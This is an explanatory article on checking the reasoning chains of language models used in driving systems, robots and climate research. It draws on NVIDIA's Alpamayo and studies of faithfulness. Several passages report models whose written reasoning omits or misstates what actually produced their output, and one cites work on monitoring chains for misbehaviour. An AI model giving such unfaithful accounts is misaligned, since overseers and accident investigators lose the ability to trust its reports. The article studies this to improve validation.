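# Validating the reasoning of language models in safety-critical uses: driving and climate research

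## What a reasoning chain is and what validating it means

A reasoning chain is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before it gives an answer or chooses an action. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a rationale. Developers first had models write these chains because doing so improved the answers. The chains are in ordinary language, so people and other programs can also read them. Developers of driving systems, robots and tools for climate research now propose to rely on them as evidence that a system works properly. Validating a reasoning chain means gathering evidence that it has the properties a particular use depends on. A chain can have some of these properties and lack others.

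### How a model produces a chain

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. It produces the reasoning chain this way, followed by the answer. Many models write a chain only if prompted to. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain before it answers.

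*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) explains why written steps help. A model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. By writing out partial results and using them as input for later tokens, it can spend more computation on a harder question. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, describes the earlier tokens as an external memory. It also covers reasoning in which a model combines several facts inside its layers and writes down only the result. A model that writes a chain can still reason this way, so the reasoning it writes may differ from the reasoning that produced its answer.

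A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text and outputs movements, sometimes with a reasoning chain. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the usual design as a model for images and text followed by an action decoder. Alpamayo, a driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA, is prompted to give its reasoning and then the car's future path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the language part of Alpamayo receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a chain that links a driving decision to its causes. The action part then refines random noise over several rounds into values for acceleration and curvature, which determine the path.

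During those rounds, the action part uses the stored internal state of the language part. That state covers the images and the motion history as well as the chain, so the path can depend directly on the images, whatever the chain contains. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a further training stage that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the chain consistent with the driving.

### Safety-critical uses

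A use is safety-critical when a system failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Driving is a clear case. Only seconds pass between a wrong output and a collision, which is too little time for anyone to read a chain and step in, so most of the checking has to happen before the car goes on the road. A runtime monitor, a component that checks the system while it operates, does the rest and can trigger a fallback such as an emergency stop.

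Errors in climate research cause harm more slowly, through decisions that other people make. Suppose a language model helps estimate the highest storm tide at a harbour, and its reasoning chain adds two heights without correcting for their different reference levels. The estimate goes into a report, engineers use the report to design a flood wall, and twenty years later the sea comes over the top. There was ample time to check the chain, but nothing exposed the mistake in those twenty years, whereas a car's misjudgement of distances will probably show up on a test track. Each person who handled the figure may have assumed that someone before them had checked it.

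### Four questions about a chain

Take a car on a street with a pedestrian some way ahead. Its model writes the following chain, and the car brakes:

1. A pedestrian is in the lane ahead.
2. The road is dry, and at the present speed the stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the pedestrian.
3. The car can therefore stop before it reaches the pedestrian.
4. The car should brake now.

We first assume that nothing is wrong with this chain. We then change the case in four ways, one at a time, to show four different ways the chain can go wrong.

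Suppose first that the cameras show standing water, but the chain contains the claim that the road is dry. A claim is grounded when the sensor data, dataset or document it describes supports it, so this claim is not grounded. Step 3 still follows from step 2, the model did rely on its estimate of the stopping distance, and the car brakes as step 4 requires. But the car may hit the pedestrian, because it needs more room to stop on a wet road.

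Suppose the road is dry again, but step 2 now gives the braking distance, the distance the car covers once the brakes have taken hold. A step is valid when it follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. Step 3 is unchanged, but it is no longer valid because it leaves out the distance the car covers before the brakes act. Every claim in the chain is still true, and the car stops in time because the pedestrian happens to be far enough away. If the pedestrian were closer, the same step could lead to a collision.

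The third change leaves the original text intact. The claims are grounded, the steps are valid and the car brakes. However, the model braked because of the brake lights of a van in front, and it would have braked without the pedestrian. A chain is faithful when it reports the factors that actually produced the output, so this chain is unfaithful. With the same pedestrian and no van, the car might drive on. Detecting unfaithfulness requires an experiment, not just a reading of the chain. In an intervention test, for example, the tester changes or removes the chain, keeps all other inputs fixed and observes whether the output changes.

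In the last case, the text is again the original one, ending in a decision to brake, but the car holds its speed. The system lacks reasoning-action coherence, the agreement between the action in the chain and the action that the system takes. This failure is hard to separate completely from unfaithfulness. The chain cannot fully explain why the car kept going, so it is also unfaithful as an account of the car's path. It may still be a faithful account of the written decision, in which case the fault lies between the decision and the path. Coherence can also be present without faithfulness, as in the van example.

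Grounding and validity are the easiest of these properties to confuse. In a survey of evaluation methods, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) illustrate the difference with the false sentence that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the model's source document gives the year as 1955, the sentence is ungrounded. If earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the sentence is invalid. A verifier (a program or model that accepts or rejects a step or a whole chain) can detect the invalidity from the chain alone, but it needs the document to detect that the sentence is ungrounded.

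All of this requires the chain to be checkable, meaning that its claims are specific enough for a person or program to test. "Conditions ahead call for caution, so the car should slow down" is not checkable, because it is hard to think of a camera image that would contradict it.

Papers use these words differently. Lee and Hockenmaier found "faithfulness" used both for consistency with the query and earlier steps and for accuracy about the model's internal process. Their own "coherence" concerns whether earlier steps supply what a later step presupposes, and does not involve actions. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) distinguishes "context faithfulness", which is close to grounding but also allows valid deductions from the source, from "process faithfulness", which is faithfulness as defined above. A developer who says a system's reasoning is faithful may therefore have only compared it with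 documents, without testing the model's process.

### Why a correct answer does not vouch for the chain

The imaginary car that confused braking distance with stopping distance stopped in time, so a test that recorded only whether it stopped would have passed it. Far stronger, real systems also reach right answers with false steps in their reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recorded separately whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first false one. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step.

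Most of these errors did not affect the argument. The model made eight in exploratory passages or repaired them before the end, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that left the requested answer unchanged. The argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions. One question asked, in part, whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin moves up or down when a player puts a mute on the bridge. The model answered "down", reasoning that an amplitude decreases. The frequency does move down, but because the mute adds mass. In the other solution, the model had to count the values in a series that lie below 14, and it wrongly treated two of them as equal. Both are below 14, at about 11.79 and 11.85, so the count was still correct.

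Finding such errors takes judgement. The researchers used two independent sets of labels, one from physicists and one from a debate between language models. For solutions covered by both sets, the labels agreed on whether there was an error 79.3% of the time. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels for right answers with a false step.

Rates are higher in other studies. Pham and colleagues had annotators mark every step in 437 chains that answered questions from supplied passages. Among the chains with at least one bad step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer, compared with 24 of 107, or 22%, in the physics data. Neither rate should be expected in ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues deliberately picked chains on which automatic judges disagreed, and Yeadon and colleagues picked questions at the limit of what the models could do. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*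 (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of correct answers, measured by a score of the paper's own design. It covers only three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

### Why a plausible chain does not vouch for the answer

The chain about the wet road reads as well as the original. Its steps follow from one another and its tone is the same, so only someone who looks at the camera images can tell that it starts from a false claim. Even good grounding does not guarantee a correct answer, since Pham and colleagues also found chains with no bad step that ended in a wrong one.

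Readers struggle to tell sound chains from unsound ones by their surface. In a pilot study for the physics work, six annotators judged whether 18 solutions were coherent. They gave the same verdict in 92.2% of their judgements, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question because it carried almost no information. They also asked eight language models to find errors in the full set of solutions without giving them the right answers. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed. The models averaged 0.637, where guessing gives 0.5, and the best reached 0.844.

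### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Much later work relies on this distinction. They wrote about earlier kinds of explanation, such as heat maps over the words of an input, but the distinction applies to reasoning chains with little change. To illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation, they describe a judge who receives one with a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who would be better off with an obviously poor explanation.

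Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model's process, and if they could, they would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to match that process to help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has no connection with how the model works.

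Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against accepting a system as interpretable because of how its designers built it. For example, a driving model may write its chain before it moves, which means the chain could influence the path but doesn't show that it does. Because any explanation simplifies, a search for counterexamples will nearly always succeed, so they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input. A driving model's chains might be faithful enough to use at daytime crossings but not at night.

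Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference to the output, so that replacing it with its opposite would not leave the output the same.
- Causal dependence: the output results from the reasoning in the chain and not from some other cause for which the chain is a cover.
- Completeness: the chain includes every factor that was critical to the output.
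- Soundness: the reasoning meets the standards of correct reasoning in its field, such as those of logic or law.

A complete chain needs to include only the causes that mattered, not all of the model's internal computation. The chain from the car behind the van fails the first three conditions. Its step about the pedestrian made no difference, the braking had another cause, and the text never mentions the brake lights.

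It is less clear whether faithfulness requires soundness. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. It seems better to treat soundness as part of validity, not faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues do this, pointing out that a chain may reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. The car that mixed up its two distances had such a chain, and an engineer could read it to find and correct the mistake. Barez and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful chain, in which a car's vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The chain contains the words "no obstacles ahead", so the engineers look for the wrong fault.

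## Deciding what the reasoning will be relied on for

Whether a chain of thought is good enough depends on what people will rely on it for, so a validator has to establish the use before choosing any tests. If engineers use an unfaithful chain to explain a failure, it leads them to look for the wrong fault. The same chain may do no harm in a training set, where nobody needs to know what went on inside the model that wrote it. A validator who hasn't established how the chain will be used can easily collect good evidence for the wrong property, for example by showing that a car describes each street accurately when the description doesn't affect the car's path.

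### Five roles and what each one needs

The proposals for driving systems, robots and research tools give reasoning chains five main roles:

- Training signal: developers train a model on chains, or reward it for writing good ones. The model that finally drives may write none.
- Input to the planner: the component that chooses the movement uses the chain, or the decision at the end of it.
- Explanation after an incident: investigators read the stored chain to find out why the system acted as it did.
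- Live cross-check: a runtime monitor compares the chain with the sensor data and the planned movement while the system operates.
- Draft analysis: an expert reads the chain as a piece of work, corrects it and takes responsibility for the result.

The table below applies the four questions from the previous section to each role. "Needed" means a chain without the property is unfit for the role. "To be found out" means someone has to establish whether the chain has the property, but a negative answer is also useful.

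| Role | Are the claims grounded? | Are the steps valid? | Is the chain faithful? | Does the action match the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Needed in most examples | Needed in most examples | Not needed | Needed in most examples |
| Input to the planner | Needed | Needed | Needed in part | Needed |
| Explanation after an incident | To be found out | To be found out | Needed | To be found out |
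| Live cross-check | To be found out | To be found out | Not needed | To be found out |
| Draft analysis | Needed by the end of the review | Needed by the end of the review | Not needed | Needed if the model runs code |

A training set can tolerate some bad reasoning chains because the model learns from a great many examples. *Alpamayo-R1* makes this argument for its own machine-written labels. Repeated errors are more serious because the model learns them as a pattern. Faithfulness does not matter for this role. A person or another model often writes the label after watching the recording, and the label only has to give a good reason for what the car did. Good labels do not guarantee good driving, so the trained model needs its own driving tests.

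When the chain is an input to the planner, its errors can directly affect how the car moves. A false claim that the road is dry is as dangerous as a faulty step in working out the stopping distance. The chain must also be faithful in one respect. A developer who cites checks on the chain as evidence of safe driving has to show that changing the chain changes the path, which is close to what Barez and colleagues call causal relevance. The chain does not have to be complete, because the planner may properly take details such as the exact position of a kerb from the camera images.

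Investigators can use a reasoning chain that contains mistakes, since a mistake may be what they are looking for. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the Alpamayo driving models, reasoning chains help engineers diagnose whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or action generation. These correspond, respectively, to an ungrounded claim, an invalid step and a mismatch between chain and action. None of these diagnoses is reliable if the chain is unfaithful, because the mistake in the text may not have contributed to the crash.

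A runtime monitor is also meant to find faults, and it can be useful even if the reasoning is unfaithful, just as the users in Jacovi and Goldberg's example could benefit from random highlighting. In the example of the car that braked because of a van, the monitor would find a pedestrian, a decision to brake and a braking car, and it would rightly not intervene. Blind spots that the chain and the path share are a bigger problem. If the model overlooks the pedestrian, neither the chain nor the path will account for the pedestrian, so the two will agree. To catch this, the monitor needs its own way of detecting pedestrians.

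An expert can judge a draft analysis on its merits, just as a mathematician can judge a proof without knowing how its author found it. The storm-tide estimate that mixed two reference levels is wrong however the model arrived at it. If the model also runs code, the expert has to check that the code does what the reasoning chain describes, such as converting the two heights to the same level.

A reasoning chain used in several roles must meet the requirements of each. A carmaker might write chains to train its models, store the chains its cars produce, and later give those stored chains to accident investigators. It would then need evidence that the stored chains are faithful, which it did not need for training.

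### The case for reasoning in vehicles and robots

Many driving models learn by imitating recorded driving. They do well in common situations but less well in rare ones (the "long tail"), which have few examples in the recordings. A model that reasons before it acts might handle rare situations better, because it can draw on general knowledge from its language training and compare several courses of action.

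A system by Azarafza and colleagues (2024) is a simple example of reasoning used as an input to control. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 driving methods by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how the language model receives a list of detected objects and the state of the vehicle, works through a fixed sequence of arithmetic and common-sense steps, and produces brake and speed commands in CARLA, a driving simulator. A validator can redo the arithmetic, but that would not reveal an object missing from the list, since every later step could still be correct. Tang and colleagues note that in staged reasoning generally, perception errors can pass through a well-structured chain.

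In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model for robots, to reason before each action. The model writes a plan, the current sub-task and the next motion, along with the positions of the gripper and relevant objects in the camera image. They report that the success rate rose by 28 percentage points on tasks that tested generalisation, without any additional robot data. People could also correct the robot's behaviour in ordinary language. The object positions make this reasoning unusually easy to check, because a reviewer can draw them on the image and see whether the objects are there.

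There are also good reasons to doubt that text is the right medium. Tang and colleagues point out that "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" are far apart in meaning, although a driver has to steer around both in the same way. Language also describes distances and movements only indirectly, and a long chain of reasoning takes time to write. Tang and colleagues also warn that a chain that only describes the scene may rationalise an action that a separate component produced.

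Some developers reduce the delay by having the model reason only when necessary. AdaThinkDrive, which *Alpamayo-R1* cites, learned through reinforcement learning when to write a chain and when to act directly. This may suit a chain that serves as planner input, but accident investigators may find that there is no chain for the seconds they need to examine.

### How Alpamayo turns images into a path

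NVIDIA's Alpamayo is the most fully documented of these proposals. The first version takes images from four cameras, two facing forward (wide-angle and telephoto) and two facing to the sides. According to its model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), it receives four frames from each camera, covering 0.4 seconds, and 16 earlier positions of the car. Users can add a text command.

These inputs go to the language backbone, Cosmos-Reason, which has 8.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). NVIDIA had already trained Cosmos-Reason to answer questions about physical scenes. The backbone writes its chain of reasoning, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. At a construction site, for example, the model wrote that the car was moving to the right to avoid the barriers.

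A separate decoder with 2.3 billion parameters then produces the path from the backbone's stored internal states. It starts with 64 pairs of random numbers. In each round it computes a direction in which to change them, given the stored states, and takes a small step:

new values = old values + step size × computed direction

The default is ten rounds with a step size of 0.1. Each of the 64 final pairs gives an acceleration and a curvature for one tenth of a second, so together they cover 6.4 seconds.

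A simple model of vehicle motion converts the pairs into positions. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the first pair has an acceleration of −3 metres per second squared, its speed after a tenth of a second is 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 9.7 metres per second. The distance it covers is the average of the two speeds times the duration, or 9.85 × 0.1 = 0.985 metres. Its heading turns by the curvature times that distance, which is zero on a straight road. Repeating the calculation 64 times gives 64 points, each with a position and a heading.

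The motion model helps keep the path physically drivable even if the chain is nonsense, so a smooth path is no evidence of sound reasoning. The decoder also never receives the decision as a command. If the chain ends in "stop", that word affects the path only through the stored states, where the information the backbone extracted from the images can outweigh it.

### What NVIDIA claims for written reasoning

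*Alpamayo-R1* claims three benefits for reasoning in text. Such reasoning should improve safety, because the model can consider what would happen if it acted differently and because other components could cross-check the text while the car drives. It should make decisions easier to interpret, because people can read the reasons. It should also provide richer training signals through rewards that a program can verify. Together, these claims cover every role in the table except draft analysis.

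Most of the evidence concerns the quality of the driving. In an open-loop test on difficult scenes, a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model proposed six paths per scene. The researchers measured how far the best of the six lay from the path the recorded car took. The distance averaged 0.994 metres for a version that produced only paths and 0.868 metres for one that wrote a chain first, about 12% less. A third version, which wrote only brief action labels without causes, averaged 0.928 metres. So about half of the gain did not require the model to give reasons.

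In a closed-loop test on 75 difficult scenes, the car left the road in 11% of scenes with reasoning and 17% without. It came too close to another road user in 3% of scenes with reasoning and 4% without, but the margins of error were two and three percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. The average distance between these events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres with reasoning. When the researchers counted only the close encounters for which the car was to blame, the distance was 0.86 kilometres without reasoning and 0.87 with it. NVIDIA now gives the reduction in close encounters as 35% on its reference page, but the paper reports a 25% reduction in close encounters and a 35% reduction in leaving the road.

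These tests support the use of reasoning chains in training, and they are consistent with the chains being a useful input to the planner. They don't show that the text explains the path. Training on chains may improve the backbone's internal states so that the car drives better, even if the words the backbone writes at a particular moment have little effect. The paper mentioned the cross-check on the planner only as a possibility.

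Writing the chain also takes time. On an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell graphics card, the model took 99 milliseconds to get from image to path with a 40-token chain and 29 without it. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers almost a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. The 99-millisecond total was just inside the limit of about 100 milliseconds that *Alpamayo-R1* gives as typical for driving. NVIDIA reports that a test car running the model drove through city traffic without human intervention.

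### Which versions exist and where they run

As of August 2026, NVIDIA lists three versions. The path error in the table is the distance between the recorded path and the best of six proposals, on difficult scenes. The closed-loop score comes from NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim. *Alpamayo-R1* defines it as the average number of kilometres between events in which the car leaves the road or comes too close to another road user. All the figures are NVIDIA's own.

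| Version | Parameters | Main additions | Path error | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 Nano (formerly Alpamayo-R1) | 10 billion | First open version | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 10 billion | Navigation instructions, answers to questions | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | All-round camera view, boxes that locate objects in the image | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

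The newest version is more than three times the size of its predecessor but only slightly better on these two measures, and the closed-loop margins overlap. On NVIDIA's test of reasoning quality in unfamiliar scenes, it scored 0.433, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

NVIDIA first published the weights of Alpamayo 1 for non-commercial use, and a copy of its model card from June 2026 still contained those terms. When NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August 2026, it extended a permissive licence called OpenMDW to the whole family. The current version, OpenMDW-1.1, allows commercial use of all three models, and developers may sell smaller models derived from them without further permission from NVIDIA. The program code has a separate open-source licence, Apache 2.0. An outside validator can therefore run the models and carry out intervention tests on them, but cannot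 check what they learned from because NVIDIA keeps the training recordings private.

NVIDIA describes all three versions as teacher models for use in data centres. They are not meant to run in production cars. Developers use a teacher's outputs or internal features to train a smaller student model, which runs on NVIDIA's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. NVIDIA named this process, known as distillation, as one of Alpamayo's uses at launch. The company expects the first production vehicles with distilled models around late 2026 or early 2027. The test car in the paper was a research demonstration.

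In production, then, Alpamayo's chains serve mainly as a training signal. Yet NVIDIA also recommends them for safety validation, including work towards ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A safety engineer should ask which model wrote the chain and which model was driving. A student model that learned only from the teacher's paths may write no chain at all. The teacher can produce one for the same scene afterwards, but that chain gives the teacher's reasons for its own path, not the student's. Even a student that writes its own chains has different parameters from the teacher, so tests of the teacher's faithfulness don't carry over to it.

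Another use that NVIDIA lists would make the chain's influence easier to test. Alpamayo 2 Super can output a short statement of intent, such as "yield" or "change lanes", for a conventional planner to act on. If the planner receives nothing else from the model, the model can affect the vehicle's movement only through that statement. A tester can then replace "yield" with "accelerate" and see what the planner does.

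### Reasoning in internal codes instead of text

A driving model can reason without words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) describes Latent-CoT-Drive, a model that reasons in latent codes, which are lists of numbers inside the model with no set translation into language. The paper gives three reasons for avoiding text: it represents geometry and the interaction of road users poorly, it takes time to generate, and the car may not follow it, for example by turning right after the text called for a left turn.

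The model first condenses the last second of surrounding traffic into two codes. It then proposes one second of its own movement in ten tokens and predicts the surrounding traffic during that second in two more codes. It does this five times to reach five seconds into the future, then works through a second possible future in the same way. The two futures take (10 + 2) × 5 × 2 = 120 tokens, after which the model chooses its final 6.4-second path. The researchers first trained it on examples built from the recorded movements of other road users, then rewarded it for final paths close to the one the recorded car took.

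In an open-loop test on 23,758 clips, the planned path was on average 1.626 metres from the recorded one, compared with 1.762 metres for a version without reasoning and 1.650 metres for a text-reasoning model built like Alpamayo. The planned path led to a collision within five seconds in 0.84% of clips, compared with 2.21% without reasoning and 0.91% with text reasoning.

The latent model has a clear advantage over the model with no reasoning, but it is unclear whether it is better than the text model. The text model did better on three of the six measures, including how often the path left the road within five seconds. Tan and colleagues write that their model had the lower error in every type of scene, but their breakdown shows this for only 6 of 15 types. For instance, the text model was more accurate around pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and when another vehicle cut in.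 The comparison was also uneven in both directions, because the text model had learned from over a hundred times as much driving data, while only the latent model had gone through the final reward training.

Tan and colleagues also claim that their system is faster, but they give no running times. Their default setting uses 120 tokens, whereas the text model wrote about 72 on average. Settings with as few as 24 tokens still improved on a model without reasoning, though in those tests the researchers supplied the true positions of other road users. Running times are available for OneVL, another latent system in Tang and colleagues' survey. It took 4.46 seconds, compared with 6.58 for a version with written reasoning, and its planning score was slightly higher. Both times are far too long for a moving car, so the comparison shows only that codes can be faster than text.

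A reviewer can still see part of Latent-CoT-Drive's reasoning. Its proposed movements use the same tokens as its final path, so they can be plotted on a map. But its traffic predictions are codes, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the model offers no easy way to turn them back into something people can interpret. The predictions pictured in their paper come from a version that received the true positions of other vehicles. With the working model, a reviewer might see that it proposed pulling out and then waited, but could not tell whether it had predicted that a van beside the car would cut in or had not detected the van at all. An engineer could train another model to decode the predictions, but would then have to validate that model too.

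It is also unclear whether latent reasoning influences a model's output. Tan and colleagues argue that their model uses its proposals, because the final path is close to the nearer of the two, at an average distance of 0.581 metres. But the two proposals are only 0.353 metres apart on average, so the final path is typically further from both than they are from each other. A model would also compute similar paths from the same images even if it ignored its proposals. A more convincing test would be to replace a proposal with a very different one and see whether the final path changed.

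Codes of this kind are useless to an expert who needs a draft to review, and they give accident investigators little they can use. They can serve as an input to the planner, but nobody can check their claims and steps one by one, so the developer has to rely on driving tests. Tang and colleagues suggest that text may be most useful during training, after which the model can act through shorter text, internal codes or a direct path. A car built that way could benefit from written reasoning during training but leave none for an investigator to read.

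## Producing reasoning that can be checked

A developer who wants a chain of reasoning that monitors or investigators can use has to train the model to write one. The two usual methods are imitation, in which the model learns to predict example texts, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for good results. Both can produce fluent and accurate chains, but neither requires a chain to describe what produced the output.

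### Why ordinary training leaves faithfulness open

Imitation adjusts the model's parameters so that the examples become more probable. *Alpamayo-R1* uses it to teach a driving model the chain and the path together, given the camera images and the car's recent motion. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log p(chain and path | observations)

By the ordinary rules of probability, it splits into two parts:

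loss = −log p(chain | observations) − log p(path | observations and chain)

The first part of the loss falls when the model reproduces the labeller's chain. The second falls when it predicts the recorded path, with both the images and the chain available to it. If the images are enough to predict the path, the model can ignore the chain and still reach a low loss. It would then imitate the labeller's chain well but work out the path separately.

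Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer. The model generates several chains of reasoning, and training makes the ones that ended in a right answer more probable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading chains to detect misbehaviour, describes how such training shapes a chain only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. This favours useful chains, but a useful chain can still omit something that influenced the answer. For example, a model that guesses the answer from a hint in the question gets the same reward whether or not its chain mentions the hint.

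### An experiment with corrupted arithmetic

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied the problem in very small models that do arithmetic. Each training example had three parts:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first part is the question, the second is a one-step reasoning chain, and the third is the answer. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap round after 96 and −1 becomes 96.

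The researchers trained three-layer models from scratch on two million of these examples. In some examples, they replaced one of the first two numbers in the question, or the first number in the reasoning step, with a random one and left the answer unchanged. A corrupted example might be 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96. Across the experiments, the corruption rate ranged from 1 to 50% for questions and from 0.1 to 90% for reasoning steps. The researchers also trained models on clean data.

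They used two definitions of faithfulness:

- Consistency: the reasoning step and the answer are both correct for the question.
- Intervention: the step is correct, and the answer also follows the step when a tester changes it. Given 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19, a model that relies on the step answers 31, and a model that ignores it answers 96.

The first definition concerns correctness, and only the second tests what produced the answer. A model can satisfy the first without using its reasoning chain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first definition cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation added afterwards.

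With clean data, a model can reach a perfect score by using the step or by solving the question directly, so nothing in the data favours faithful reasoning. The models still learned to use the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, because 18 − 19 takes one operation and the full question takes two. They support this explanation with the finding that longer questions, which widened the gap in difficulty, led to less unfaithfulness.

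The models also stayed faithful when a small share of the steps was wrong. Unfaithfulness rose sharply once that share passed a threshold, which depended on how often the questions were also wrong. Above the threshold, changing the step had little effect on the answer, and models often wrote a wrong step followed by a right answer. The corrupted example shows why, since the question still helps predict 96 but the step 50 − 19 does not.

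Faithfulness could also disappear during training. At moderate corruption rates, the models first learned the format, then relied on the step, and after a mixed phase ignored it. Their uncertainty about the answer rose temporarily in the mixed phase, which Wang and colleagues interpret as an early form of self-checking. A validator who tested such a model early in training would have found faithful reasoning that the finished model lacked.

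These models are far simpler than a driving model, which may not have the same thresholds. But the mechanism is plausible for driving. If the reasoning chains in the training data often give the wrong reason for a movement, they predict the path poorly, and using them would do little to improve the model's predictions. Better labels may therefore improve faithfulness as well as grounding, though they can't guarantee it.

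### How NVIDIA labels a driving decision

*Alpamayo-R1* identifies three common faults in the reasoning labels of earlier driving datasets. Some labels give vague advice, such as to be cautious. Others list things that did not affect the decision, such as sunny weather. Others cite events from later in the recording, because the labeller watched all of it before writing. Training on these labels teaches a model to cite causes that have not yet appeared in its input.

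NVIDIA designed its Chain of Causation labels to remove these faults. Human annotators work as follows:

1. Choose the moment. A program selects 20-second recordings in which the car makes a definite decision, such as stopping behind another vehicle. The labelled moment is usually half a second before the car starts to respond. For a stop at a traffic light, it is never earlier than the change to yellow or red, so the label cannot cite a red light that was still green.
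2. List the visible causes. The annotator looks at the two seconds before that moment and notes the objects, signals and road features that could affect the decision.
3. Name the decision. The annotator now watches the next six seconds, discards illegal or unsafe driving, and picks the car's first decision from a fixed list. The list has seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, and a label can contain at most one of each. It distinguishes, for example, between moving over within the lane and briefly crossing the lane line.
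4. Write the chain. It links the decision to causes from step 2. It can also mention the route or a traffic rule.
5. Check the label. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10 to 20% again. They reject circular reasoning and wrong or missing causes, and they prefer the immediate cause. When a car stops behind a queue at a red light, the label should name the stopped car in front, not the light.

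Some decisions take longer to prepare, such as a lane change that requires waiting for a gap. For these, the annotators label moments throughout the wait.

As an invented example, suppose a van is parked partly in the car's lane. The car moves left within the lane to pass it, and three seconds later a courier steps out from behind the van. A bad label would be:

> It is sunny and the road is wide. The car should be careful because a courier is stepping out from behind the van.

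The procedure would lead to something like this:

> The car moves left within its lane to leave room for a van parked partly in the lane ahead.

The revised version replaces "be careful" with a specific movement. It leaves out the weather and the width of the road because they don't explain that movement, and the courier because he wasn't visible at the labelled moment. A reviewer can check whether the van appears in the images and whether the path contains the movement.

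The new label can be checked, but it may still give the wrong cause. The annotator infers the cause from the recording, and the driver may have moved left to avoid a pothole that the cameras did not show clearly. A model trained on these labels learns to explain a car's movement as a careful observer would, so the reason it gives for its own driving may not be the actual cause.

People write only about a tenth of the labels. NVIDIA uses general-purpose models such as GPT-5, which follow similar steps, to write the rest. A program finds the moments to label by detecting changes in the car's motion. The labelling model then receives the video at two frames per second, along with the car's path. The dataset has 700,000 video segments.

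NVIDIA evaluated the labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The questions covered the decision, whether the causes were present, and whether the causes were linked to the decision. GPT-5's judgements agreed with human ones 92% of the time. On the causal link, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones. This is a large improvement, but it is relative, so readers can't tell from it how many labels still gave a bad cause. NVIDIA also gives GPT-5 as an example of a labelling model, so GPT-5 may have missed the kinds of errors it makes itself. Its agreement with people reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out.

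### Rewards for the chain and the path

Alpamayo's training has three stages. First, the model learns to express a path as 128 tokens, two for each tenth of a second, and the separate decoder learns to produce the same paths as continuous values. Second, the model learns to imitate the Chain of Causation labels. NVIDIA found that after this stage the model could still name causes that were not in the scene or contradict its own path. At one stop sign, in its reasoning the car stopped and then drove on, but in its path the car stopped and stayed there.

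The third stage, reinforcement learning, is meant to correct this. The model produces several chains and paths for the same scene, and three rewards score each pair:

- Reasoning: a second model, the critic, compares the chain with the label and a set of camera images from the labelled moment. It gives a score from 0 to 5.
- Consistency: a program turns the path into simple movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the chain. The score is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise.
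- Path quality: the score depends on the distance from the recorded path, on collisions and on abrupt changes in acceleration.

Training favours the pairs that score above the average for their scene:

advantage = reward − average reward in the group

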